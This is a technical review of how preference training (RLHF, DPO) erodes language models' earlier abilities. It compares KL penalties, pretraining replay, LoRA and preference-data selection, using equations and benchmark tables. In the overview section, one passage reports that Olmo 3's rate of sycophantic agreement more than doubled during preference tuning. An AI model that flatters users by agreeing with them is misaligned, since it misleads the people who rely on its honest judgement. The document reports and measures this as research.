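# Distillation, LoRA and regularisation against forgetting in preference training of language models

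## What preference training changes and what it can erase

Preference training is a late stage of language model development in which developers adjust the model using judgements about which of two answers is better. It makes models more useful and easier to deal with, but it can also make them worse at things they could already do, such as translating, answering questions about a passage or replying in a fixed format. Researchers have tried to prevent this loss, chiefly by penalising drift from the earlier model, using low-rank adapters (LoRA), and distilling from an earlier version of the model. These methods are useful only if they preserve old abilities without giving up most of the benefit of preference training, so researchers need to measure both.

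### From pretrained model to assistant

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about a governor, a gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

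Instruction tuning accounts for part of the difference. Developers keep the next-token objective but apply it to examples of requests with good answers, from which the model learns the question-and-answer format. Preference training, which comes next, works on whole answers instead of single tokens and also supplies examples of what to avoid.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern at OpenAI with InstructGPT, a family of models built from GPT-3. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstration answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked four to nine answers per prompt for another 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict those rankings. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning against the reward model, using 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Labelers preferred the outputs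 of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. The preferences were noisy, however, as the roughly 40 contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

More recent recipes keep this order and add to it. The open models described in *Olmo 3* (2025) go through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Human judges have also become less central. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs automatically label an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The same paper found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference tuning, and that the increase persisted afterwards.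 So preference training can add unwanted habits as well as remove abilities.

The starting model is the model just before preference training. Its weights are θ0, and π0 is its probability distribution over possible answers. In the recipes above, it has already been instruction-tuned.

### From preference pairs to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. To turn such pairs into a training signal, most methods assume that every answer has a hidden numerical reward r and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer depends on the gap between two rewards. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

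$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of zero gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change it. To build a reward model, developers usually take the instruction-tuned model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and minimise −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the collected pairs.

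A reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and it is accurate only on answers that resemble the ones in its training data. A language model that maximises reward and nothing else can wander off to strange answers with high scores. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drift from the starting model:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

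Here π_θ is the model in training and the coefficient β sets the price of drift.

### KL divergence and its two directions

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Swapping p and q changes the result, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose the starting model gives each of two answers to a prompt with probability 0.5, and the trained model gives them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence from the trained model to the starting model is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. In the other direction it is 0.51 nats.

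The gap widens if training goes further. If the trained model stops giving the second answer altogether, the first figure rises only to 0.69 nats, while the second becomes infinite. The objective above uses the first direction, from trained to starting model, so it heavily penalises answers that the starting model would almost never have given, but only lightly penalises the loss of answers it did give. Losing an answer that the starting model gave one time in a hundred can add only about 0.01 nats to the penalty. Developers also compute the penalty only on the prompts used in preference training, so if none of them calls for French, the objective does not directly penalise drift in French translation.

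Researchers often call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) applies this distinction to the distance between a model and its training target, with supervised fine-tuning minimising forward KL and reinforcement learning minimising reverse KL. In its experiments, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, although one would expect mode-seeking training to cause more because it moves probability quickly from one cluster of answers to another. The size of the drift from the starting model may matter more than the direction of KL being minimised, since *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets.

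### Three ways to train on preferences

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable, in steps small enough to keep training stable. The drift penalty is subtracted from the score.

Rejection sampling fine-tuning is much simpler. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the current model generates several answers to each prompt in a batch, the reward model picks the best answer to each prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning on those answers produces the next model. The cycle then repeats from the new model.

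DPO, or direct preference optimisation, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and it is expensive even to estimate because it runs over every possible answer. Rearranged, the equation expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities: r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π0(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. That leaves a loss that developers can minimise directly on preference pairs:

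$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

At the start of training, both ratios equal one and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. Both denominators are the starting model's probabilities, so DPO includes the drift penalty without needing a separate term.

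This loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios. Doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one gives the same loss as halving the chosen answer's probability and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth. This matters for forgetting because training can reduce the loss mostly by suppressing text. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, saw something close to this in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, where suppression of rejected answers accounted for more than 96% of the growth in the gap. That run included an extra term to hold the probabilities of the chosen answers in place, which probably helps explain why suppression's share was so large.

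PPO and rejection sampling train on answers the current model has just written, which makes them on-policy. DPO is normally off-policy, since it trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, often written by other models.

### Forgetting and the alignment tax

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of earlier abilities when it is trained on something new. The alignment tax is the drop in general abilities that alignment training causes. Before preference training was standard, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested for such a tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, using a long prompt of example conversations instead of training. The prompt lowered small models' scores on tasks such as coding but left large models' scores roughly unchanged.

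Ouyang and colleagues found that their preference-trained models did worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, common-sense completion and French-to-English translation. They also noted that a loss of capability from alignment, or alignment tax, would give developers a reason to use the unaligned model instead.

They compared their models with GPT-3, the pretrained model, so the comparison mixes the effects of instruction tuning with those of preference training. Lin and colleagues isolated the preference stage by measuring the alignment tax against the instruction-tuned θ0, and the figures below use that baseline where the experiments allow it. As they trained OpenLLaMA-3B by rejection sampling, the reward rose while translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling. Common-sense question answering improved at first and declined later, so testing only that ability early in the run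 would have shown a gain.

Two quantities put this on a common footing. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, define them as follows, with C for the average score on a set of general benchmarks and A for the score on alignment quality:

$$F = C(\text{before}) - C(\text{after}), \qquad R = A(\text{after}) - A(\text{before})$$

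F is forgetting and R is alignment gain, so a good method keeps F low and R high. For C, Kim and colleagues average five benchmarks that cover general knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics. For A, they use preference accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Other experiments use the average score from a reward model, or the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers to those of another model. These measures aren't interchangeable. Preference accuracy measures how the model ranks ready-made answers and doesn't show whether its own answers have improved, while a reward score is affected by any mistakes the reward model makes.

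Averaging also hides differences in forgetting between tasks. Yuan tested three tasks on company filings across eight training runs. Scores fell by 0.55 points for extracting fields from a passage, 3.52 for writing structured tool calls, and 30 for sorting queries into five fixed labels. The mean drop, about 11 points, is far from all three. The preference data had mostly rewarded long analytical answers, and the largest drop was on the task that required only a label, but Yuan claims no causal link from three tasks and one small model. Scoring can also exaggerate forgetting. Partway through training, extraction accuracy appeared to have fallen to 62% because strict string matching treated "Item 1" and "1" as different answers. It was 99% under a scorer that accepted both.

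### Why one result cannot rank two methods

Comparing two methods' final scores doesn't show which one forgets less for the same gain in alignment, because one may have been trained harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that method A gains 8 points of alignment quality and loses 5 points of general ability, while method B gains 7 and loses 1. If A had been stopped a little earlier, it might also have gained 7 points, and by then it might have lost 3 points, or only half a point. Subtracting each method's loss from its gain and comparing 3 with 6 doesn't help either, because there is no natural way to convert points of preference accuracy into points of mathematics.

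When Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on harmlessness data, the full dataset raised preference accuracy by 8.67 points and lowered general ability by 5.42. A random 5% of the same data raised preference accuracy by 7.00 and lowered general ability by 1.08. The second run used no protection against forgetting other than training on less data. Any method that slows learning will appear to protect against forgetting if one compares only its forgetting with that of a full-strength run.

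Researchers can avoid this problem by running each method at several strengths and plotting retention against alignment quality. A method's trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, shows the best retention it reaches at each level of alignment quality. One method beats another wherever its curve is higher. Kim and colleagues drew such curves by repeating their DPO training at five values of β between 0.01 and 0.5. Where a whole curve takes too much compute, researchers can instead train each method to the same alignment quality, measured by reward or preference accuracy, and then compare F. An experiment that does neither can still show that forgetting occurs, but it gives weak grounds for preferring one defence to another.

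### What the three defences restrain

Regularisation adds a term to the loss that penalises moving away from the starting model. LoRA limits the weight change to the product of two small matrices, which are trained while the original weights stay frozen. Distillation preserves outputs by training the model to match a teacher's answer probabilities. The categories overlap somewhat, since a KL penalty also acts on outputs and a distillation term is usually part of the loss.

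*A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the traditional purpose of distillation as compression, in which a large teacher model's abilities are transferred to a smaller student that is cheaper to run. With language models, the teacher is often a stronger commercial system and the student an open one. When distillation is used against forgetting, the teacher and student are typically the same size, and the teacher may have no knowledge that the student lacked at the outset. The teacher serves as a record of how the model behaved before training changed it.

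Self-distillation, in which a model serves as its own teacher, can also add new behaviour. Askell and colleagues trained a model to produce, without a prompt, the same probabilities it had produced with their 4,600-word prompt in front of the question. If the teacher is instead an unprompted earlier version of the model, the same kind of loss pulls the student back towards its old behaviour.

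## Penalising drift from the starting model, from InstructGPT to DPO

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a KL penalty, and most preference training since then has kept one in some form. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues tried to protect the model's old abilities by raising the penalty's coefficient, β, but reward fell substantially and the lost abilities did not return.

### What β controls

DPO's derivation starts from the exact solution to the penalised objective, π*, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them.

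To see why π* is the best possible model, one can rewrite the objective for a single prompt as

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0) \;=\; \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Training can't change the first term on the right, and the second is at its best when the model equals π*.

Suppose the starting model gives each of two answers half the time, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the multipliers are e and 1, so the better answer gets a probability of 73%. With β = 0.1, they are about 22,000 and 1, and the better answer gets over 99.99%. Going from an even split to near certainty raises the expected reward by 0.5 and adds 0.69 nats of divergence. At β = 1 the penalty for that divergence is 0.69, which is larger than the gain in reward, so the optimum lies between an even split and near certainty. At β = 0.1 the penalty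 is only 0.07.

β means something only in relation to the scale of the rewards. If a reward model's scores all doubled, β would have to double too for the solution to stay the same, so a β of 0.1 in one experiment may be a tighter leash than a β of 0.5 in another.

The formula also describes an optimum that training may never reach. InstructGPT used β = 0.02, at which a reward advantage of 1 would multiply an answer's odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, far more than in any practical run. With β this small, the amount of training probably limits drift at least as much as the penalty does.

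Real networks can also miss the exact solution in a harmful way. When every answer either passes or fails, the exact solution for a very small β is the starting model with the failing answers removed and the passing answers in their old proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a language model generally can't represent this distribution, but can easily learn to give one passing answer nearly every time. A small β would then push training towards that single answer. This is a qualitative prediction from theory, but it is a reason not to set β close to zero even when the reward is reliable.

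Developers originally adopted the penalty to stop the model from over-optimising the reward model, not to preserve abilities such as translation. Rafailov and colleagues add that it keeps answers varied and prevents collapse onto a few high-scoring ones. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, says KL control is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

The objective only indirectly protects abilities that the training prompts don't call on. Keeping the model close to the starting model on one kind of text probably also keeps it close on others to some extent, since the model uses the same weights for every prompt, but the objective doesn't guarantee this.

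### InstructGPT and the replay of pretraining data

InstructGPT's training prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and over 96% of the data was in English. Of the prompts the team categorised, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing, while only 2.6% asked a question about a supplied passage. The penalty therefore had little direct effect on reading comprehension or French, where the largest losses appeared.

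The paper's appendix gives separate scores for GPT-3, an instruction-tuned model, the model after PPO, and a fourth model trained with PPO plus pretraining text. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter versions, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
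| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, common-sense completion (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Compared with the instruction-tuned model, the PPO model scored about 14 points lower on SQuADv2 and about 8 points lower on both DROP and translation, but slightly higher on HellaSwag. Instruction tuning had caused the HellaSwag score to fall below GPT-3's.

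The instruction-tuned column only approximates PPO's starting model. The team trained the model in that column for sixteen passes over the demonstrations, but PPO started from a version trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

The pattern also changes with model size. At 1.3 billion parameters, the PPO model scored 48.1 on SQuADv2, slightly above the instruction-tuned model's 46.6, and both were far below GPT-3's 58.9. Most of the small model's loss therefore seems to have happened before preference training.

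To repair the losses, the team used replay, which means mixing earlier training data into the new training. They called the resulting method PPO-ptx. It adds a term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text:

$$\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

For each small batch, the program computes the PPO gradient and the pretraining gradient, multiplies the second by γ = 27.8, and updates the model with their sum. The team used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time. With only four, the model often got steadily worse at predicting pretraining text. In preliminary tests, using 32 led to better human ratings, but training took several times as long.

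Replay restored performance on SQuADv2 to GPT-3's level and raised it above that level on HellaSwag, while DROP and translation mostly recovered. It helped less when the prompt had no worked examples. In that setting, the largest model scored 59.9 on SQuADv2, compared with GPT-3's 64.3. On DROP it scored 15.2, compared with GPT-3's 27.5, though the instruction-tuned model had already fallen to 15.8.

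Labelers liked the replay models' answers about as much as those of the plain PPO models, so replay did very little harm by that measure of alignment quality. It reduced truthfulness more, as measured by TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. With the standard TruthfulQA prompt, the smallest GPT-3 answered truthfully 31% of the time, the PPO model 55%, and the replay model 30%, so replay removed the entire gain from PPO. For the largest model, replay lowered the figure only from 76% to 71%. Pretraining text contains the old errors as well as the old abilities, and a small model may have less capacity to keep the abilities without the errors.

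Replay also did not fully prevent forgetting. When the team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT-3's but gradually fell slightly below them.

The team then tested whether a stronger penalty could work as well as replay. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model without replay at a range of β values up to 2.0, a hundred times the default. They anchored the penalty to GPT-3 itself, the more favourable choice, since an anchor at the instruction-tuned model can't pull scores above that model's own level. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP didn't fully recover at any β, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply at high values. Anchoring to the model from which PPO began gave similar results. Replay, by contrast, reversed both losses at a suitable γ while reducing the reward very little.

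This is close to a full comparison of trade-off curves, because the team varied the strength of both methods and measured reward alongside the benchmarks, but it covers only one small model and two benchmarks. The result is what we would expect if the penalty acts mainly on the prompts it is computed on. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pretraining data itself was critical to keeping the pretrained model's abilities.

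The penalty still improved the answers people were rating, even though it couldn't restore reading comprehension. In a separate sweep with replay switched on, human ratings were best at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. Later researchers compared the penalty with weight averaging, and some left the penalty out when they combined PPO with LoRA.

### β in DPO and the choice of preference pairs

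In DPO, β is a parameter of the loss that controls how long each preference pair keeps changing the model. The gap between the two log-ratios in the loss, m, measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The pair's weight in the next update is σ(−βm). Every pair starts at m = 0 with a weight of 0.5, and the weight falls to about 0.05 when βm reaches 3. This happens at m = 6 nats for β = 0.5, 30 nats for β = 0.1 and 300 nats for β = 0.01. A lower β therefore lets each pair push the model much further before its influence fades.

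DPO never measures the KL divergence during training. Its loss involves only the two answers in each pair, so probability can shift to other answers without directly affecting the loss. This matters more when the pairs come from other models. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that the pairs would normally come from the starting model. When that model wasn't available, they recommended first fine-tuning the reference on the chosen answers, to reduce its mismatch with the model that produced them.

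Kim and colleagues measured the alignment tax of DPO on HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used full fine-tuning, not LoRA, with β = 0.1 and three passes over the data. They also proposed BALIGN, which selects the 5% of pairs it rates least likely to cause forgetting or waste the training. Each cell in the table gives the loss in general ability, then the gain in preference accuracy, both in points.

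| Preference data and starting model | All pairs | Random 5% | 5% chosen by BALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
| Helpfulness, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |

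The loss of general ability varies considerably between models. When trained on the full harmlessness data, Llama lost more than three times as much general ability as Qwen for a similar gain. Llama's scores fell most in grade-school mathematics (8.3 points) and instruction following (6.4 points), while its general knowledge score fell by only 3.1 points.

Training on 5% of the pairs also means far fewer updates. The harmlessness set has 42,537 pairs and each update used 128, so three passes take about 1,000 updates on the full data and about 50 on the subset. The results from the random 5% therefore mostly reflect a much shorter run. The trade-off worked well for Llama, but Qwen's preference accuracy on harmlessness rose less than half as much as it did with the full data.

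BALIGN's advantage can't come from the number of updates alone, because the random subset had the same number. In all four rows, BALIGN gained more preference accuracy than full training and lost much less general ability. On Llama's harmlessness data, its advantage over the random subset is mostly in alignment. The difference in forgetting there is 0.15 points, little more than the 0.12 points by which a single problem on HumanEval, the coding benchmark, changes the five-benchmark average.

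To choose its pairs, BALIGN combines three scores:

- **Reference margin.** This is the difference between the average log-probabilities per token that the starting model gives the chosen and rejected answers. If the margin is large and positive, the model already prefers the chosen answer and has little to learn from the pair. If it is large and negative, training has to overturn a firmly held preference. BALIGN avoids both, and for Llama it counts a positive margin three times as heavily as a negative one.
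- **Length difference.** An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so when one answer is much longer than the other, length can dominate the training signal and inflate the update. BALIGN prefers pairs of similar length.
- **Word overlap with general tasks.** BALIGN compares each pair's prompt and chosen answer with a sample of general-ability data, using TF-IDF, a method that gives distinctive words more weight. Kim and colleagues reasoned that text with similar vocabulary would pull on the same parameters, so BALIGN prefers pairs that overlap less.

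It rescales each score to between 0 and 1, adds them up (with double weight on word overlap for Qwen), and keeps the 5% with the lowest totals. This takes at most one pass of the data through the starting model.

Kim and colleagues also tested each score separately. They sorted the pairs by that score into five equal buckets, from lowest to highest risk, and trained a separate Llama model on each bucket. When pairs were sorted by reference margin, forgetting rose from 0.08 points in the lowest-risk bucket to 0.37, 0.52, 0.84 and finally 3.48 in the highest. The highest-risk bucket also produced the smallest alignment gain, 1.75 points, compared with 3.33 to 4.02 for the others. With length difference, forgetting rose less evenly, from 0.38 to 2.19 points, and alignment showed no clear trend. Word overlap had little relation to forgetting, but the alignment gain fell from 3.80 points in the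 lowest bucket to 1.67 in the highest.

All the buckets contained the same number of pairs and so received about the same number of updates, yet forgetting differed by a factor of about forty between the buckets with the largest and smallest margins. The word-overlap result goes against part of the reasoning behind the score, because conflicting gradients should have caused forgetting. The score still seems useful for finding pairs that teach the model something, since Llama's helpfulness gain fell from 4.61 points to 2.39 when Kim and colleagues dropped it.

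The study also tested other ways of selecting pairs. On Llama's helpfulness data, PD, which looks for pairs on which several small reward models agree, gained the same 4.61 points as BALIGN but lost 4.19 points of general ability, against BALIGN's 0.86. On harmlessness, Selective DPO, which keeps the pairs that are easiest for auxiliary models, gained 10.53 points and lost 5.41, as large a loss as from training on the full dataset. So about 50 updates on badly chosen pairs can cause as much forgetting as 1,000 updates on the full dataset.

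These numbers may not carry over fully to other settings. Preference accuracy here uses each answer's total log-probability, which every extra token lowers, so the measure favours shorter answers. Even after BALIGN, Llama ranked the chosen answer first in only 56% of harmlessness comparisons, up from 45%. Kim and colleagues also tuned BALIGN's settings on held-out portions of the general datasets, and a developer could do the same only for abilities they had thought to protect.

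Kim and colleagues varied β from 0.01 to 0.5. As expected from the theory, higher values generally preserved more general ability and lower values generally gave more alignment. Changing β moved a method along its trade-off curve, while BALIGN's better choice of pairs gave it a higher curve than the other methods across the range. They published these results only as a plot, so the direction of β's effect is clearer than its size.

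This result is compatible with InstructGPT, where even a hundredfold increase in β failed to restore the old scores, because a strong penalty can keep a model near where it starts without recovering what it lost earlier. Kim and colleagues measured losses from an instruction-tuned model, which was also their anchor. Ouyang and colleagues were trying to get back to GPT-3's scores, some of which instruction tuning had probably already lowered.

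### Good answers that the starting model rarely gives

The penalty discourages useful change as well as harmful drift. The exact solution multiplies the starting probabilities, so an answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero however high its reward. A rare answer's final probability depends steeply on β. If an answer has a starting probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, and all other answers get 0, its probability rises to less than three in a million at β = 1, about 2% at β = 0.1, and 99.8% at β = 0.05.

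*SAGE* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers concentrates on approaches the starting model already favoured. Even when a rare line of reasoning earns a reward, its probability grows only in proportion to its initial value.

Another problem with on-policy training is that the model can learn from an answer only after producing it, and lowering β doesn't fix this by itself. InstructGPT's whole run consisted of 256,000 answers. If a good type of answer turned up one time in a million, and training hadn't yet made it more common, a run of that length would have less than a one-in-four chance of producing it even once.

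An intermediate β may not avoid both problems. *ARMOR* (2026) examined KL penalties in on-policy reinforcement learning at the stage where over-optimisation sets in. Under ordinary penalties, the model could collapse onto a few shortcuts that the starting model already used, because reverse KL only weakly penalises dropping other valid answers, and performance fell as a result. At β = 1.0, the penalty applied equally to all departures from the starting model, including improvements. The experiments didn't use preference pairs, so they are only indirect evidence about DPO.

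*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) examines the choice of starting model. Developers often distil a large model into a small one before preference training. Distillation tends to remove rare behaviours, which Cha and Cho call low recall. They argue that the small model then produces too few good examples to learn from, and that the penalty holds back any that do appear. They recommend preference training before distillation.

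For PPO, they argue that the penalty on an answer grows without limit as its starting probability approaches zero. It does, but only logarithmically. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one in two increases its log-probability by 13.1 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.26 points of reward at InstructGPT's β of 0.02. At the β of 0.7 that Cha and Cho used with language models, the penalty is 9.2 points, which exceeds their reward cap of about 8.5.

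Their claim that pairs the starting model ranks badly wrong receive almost no update needs adjusting, because DPO does learn from such pairs but tends to stop too soon. At the first step, the model in training and the reference are identical, so every pair has the same weight of 0.5. The weight then falls as the model learns. If the starting model puts the rejected answer 50 nats ahead and β is 0.1, the pair's weight will have fallen to about 0.05 once training has closed 30 of those 50 nats, even though the model still ranks the two answers the wrong way round.

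Cha and Cho first tested the idea on a toy problem in which the true data formed eight clusters of points on a plane and the reward favoured one of them. The fuller starting model had six clusters and the compressed one had four or three. They ran PPO, DPO and a simpler reinforcement learning method twenty times at each setting, varying β and the length of training. Before training, the fuller model produced more than twice as many points in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster model. Training from the fuller model then gave higher rewards and hit the target cluster more accurately in nearly every setting, and longer training didn't make up for starting from the compressed one. At β of 1 or more, the compressed model sometimes covered more of the true data but missed the target.

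They then used SmolLM2, a family of small language models. The fuller starting model had 360 million parameters and the compressed one had 135 million. The reward was based on how probable each text was under another 135-million-parameter model, and every text began from the same one-word prompt, "The". Averaged over three runs, training the larger model and then compressing it gave better reward and a closer match to the target than compressing first, with both PPO and DPO. With DPO, however, the resulting model covered slightly less of the full range of text.

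The language-model result is weaker evidence than the toy one. The two starting models differed in size as well as recall, so the larger one may have learned better because of its size. The target also wasn't rare. Cha and Cho built the scoring model from low-temperature samples, which concentrate on the most common kinds of text, so the reward favoured text that the 360-million-parameter model already wrote often. Their case that anchoring blocks rare good behaviour therefore rests on the mathematics and the toy experiment with eight clusters. They also ran no tests of general ability, so the experiments don't measure how much retention a developer would lose by loosening the penalty to allow such behaviour.

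## LoRA in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is preference training against a reward model, as in InstructGPT. It needs a lot of memory because PPO usually keeps four models loaded: the model being trained, a frozen reference for the KL penalty, the reward model, and a value model that predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. Researchers turned to LoRA mainly to use less memory. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization of RLHF*, used it to run PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with two high-end GPUs instead of eight. They also suspected that LoRA was keeping the model from drifting too far, in which case it would also protect against forgetting.

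### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, each of which multiplies one vector of numbers to produce another. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of such a matrix, W. LoRA leaves W as it was and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \left(W + \frac{\alpha}{k}\,BA\right)h_{\text{in}}$$

Suppose h_in contains d numbers. A has k rows and d columns, so it reduces the vector to k numbers, and B expands those back to d. The inner dimension k is the rank, and α is a scaling factor. Training updates only A and B, which together are called an adapter. B normally starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the starting model.

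After training, developers can add (α/k)BA to W once and run the model at its original speed. They can also remove the adapter to recover the starting model exactly, but they lose the preference training.

Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, in which each attention matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, A and B have 32,768 entries each, so LoRA trains 65,536 parameters per matrix, or 0.4% of the full number. The team put adapters on the four attention matrices in each layer (query, key, value and output) and none on the feed-forward matrices, which hold about two-thirds of a layer's weights. Across 32 layers, these adapters have 8.4 million parameters. The team reports a total of 16.7 million, probably because the value model had its own adapters.

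Raising the rank k allows a more complex change to the model. A larger scale α increases the size of the change that the same A and B produce, so each update usually moves the model further.

### Why a low-rank change might not prevent forgetting

The output of the product BA depends on only k directions in the input. At rank 8, an input vector with no component along those eight directions gives exactly the same output as before training. If preference training relies on directions that matter for tone or refusal, and French translation relies on others, the model should retain its translation ability.

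However, a low-rank change can be large. At rank 1, BA is a column b times a row a, and it adds b(a·h_in) to the layer's output. If a lies along a direction that almost all inputs share, the adapter shifts almost every output, and the rank doesn't limit the size of b. Even a small shift can change the answer of a model that picks the most probable of five labels, if the top two labels are close in probability.

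Yuan's model lost about 30 points of accuracy at sorting queries into five labels in runs that all used LoRA. The adapters had rank 8, covered the attention matrices in 8 of the model's 32 layers, and contained 1.57 million parameters, or 0.034% of the model. Accuracy had fallen by 8.6 points after 20 updates. At the end of training, after 180 updates, accuracy in individual runs ranged from 48.8% to 76.9%, compared with 93.75% before DPO.

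The errors changed during training. At the worst point, almost 20% of answers were invalid, often labels the model had made up in the style of the real ones. By the end only about 11% were invalid, but the model was picking the wrong valid label more often than before. LoRA didn't prevent the damage. It may have reduced it, but Yuan didn't run full fine-tuning for comparison.

### PPO with LoRA on AlpacaFarm

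Sun and colleagues worked with AlpacaFarm, an open-source test bed for preference training in which language models replace human judges. They ran PPO with LoRA on 20,000 instructions, using AlpacaFarm's published instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B and reward model. They compared the results with AlpacaFarm's own PPO checkpoint, which was fully fine-tuned. They measured alignment by the win rate against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions.

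The table also includes results from a separate test in which the models wrote biographies. Win rates for the LoRA models are averages over three runs.

| Training | Win rate | Factual precision | Facts per biography | Tokens per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 37.0% | 39.7% | 19.3 | 121 |
| PPO, full fine-tuning, KL penalty | 46.7% | 34.5% | 37.1 | 248 |
| PPO, LoRA, KL penalty | 47.5% | 39.4% | 26.7 | 171 |
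| PPO, LoRA, no penalty | 48.2% | 38.4% | 33.9 | 218 |
| PPO, LoRA, Jensen-Shannon penalty | 49.8% | 38.2% | 30.7 | 199 |

Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from each of two distributions to their average. It gave the highest win rate from about step 60 onwards. The other differences between the PPO models are small. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the first three PPO results are close to a tie.

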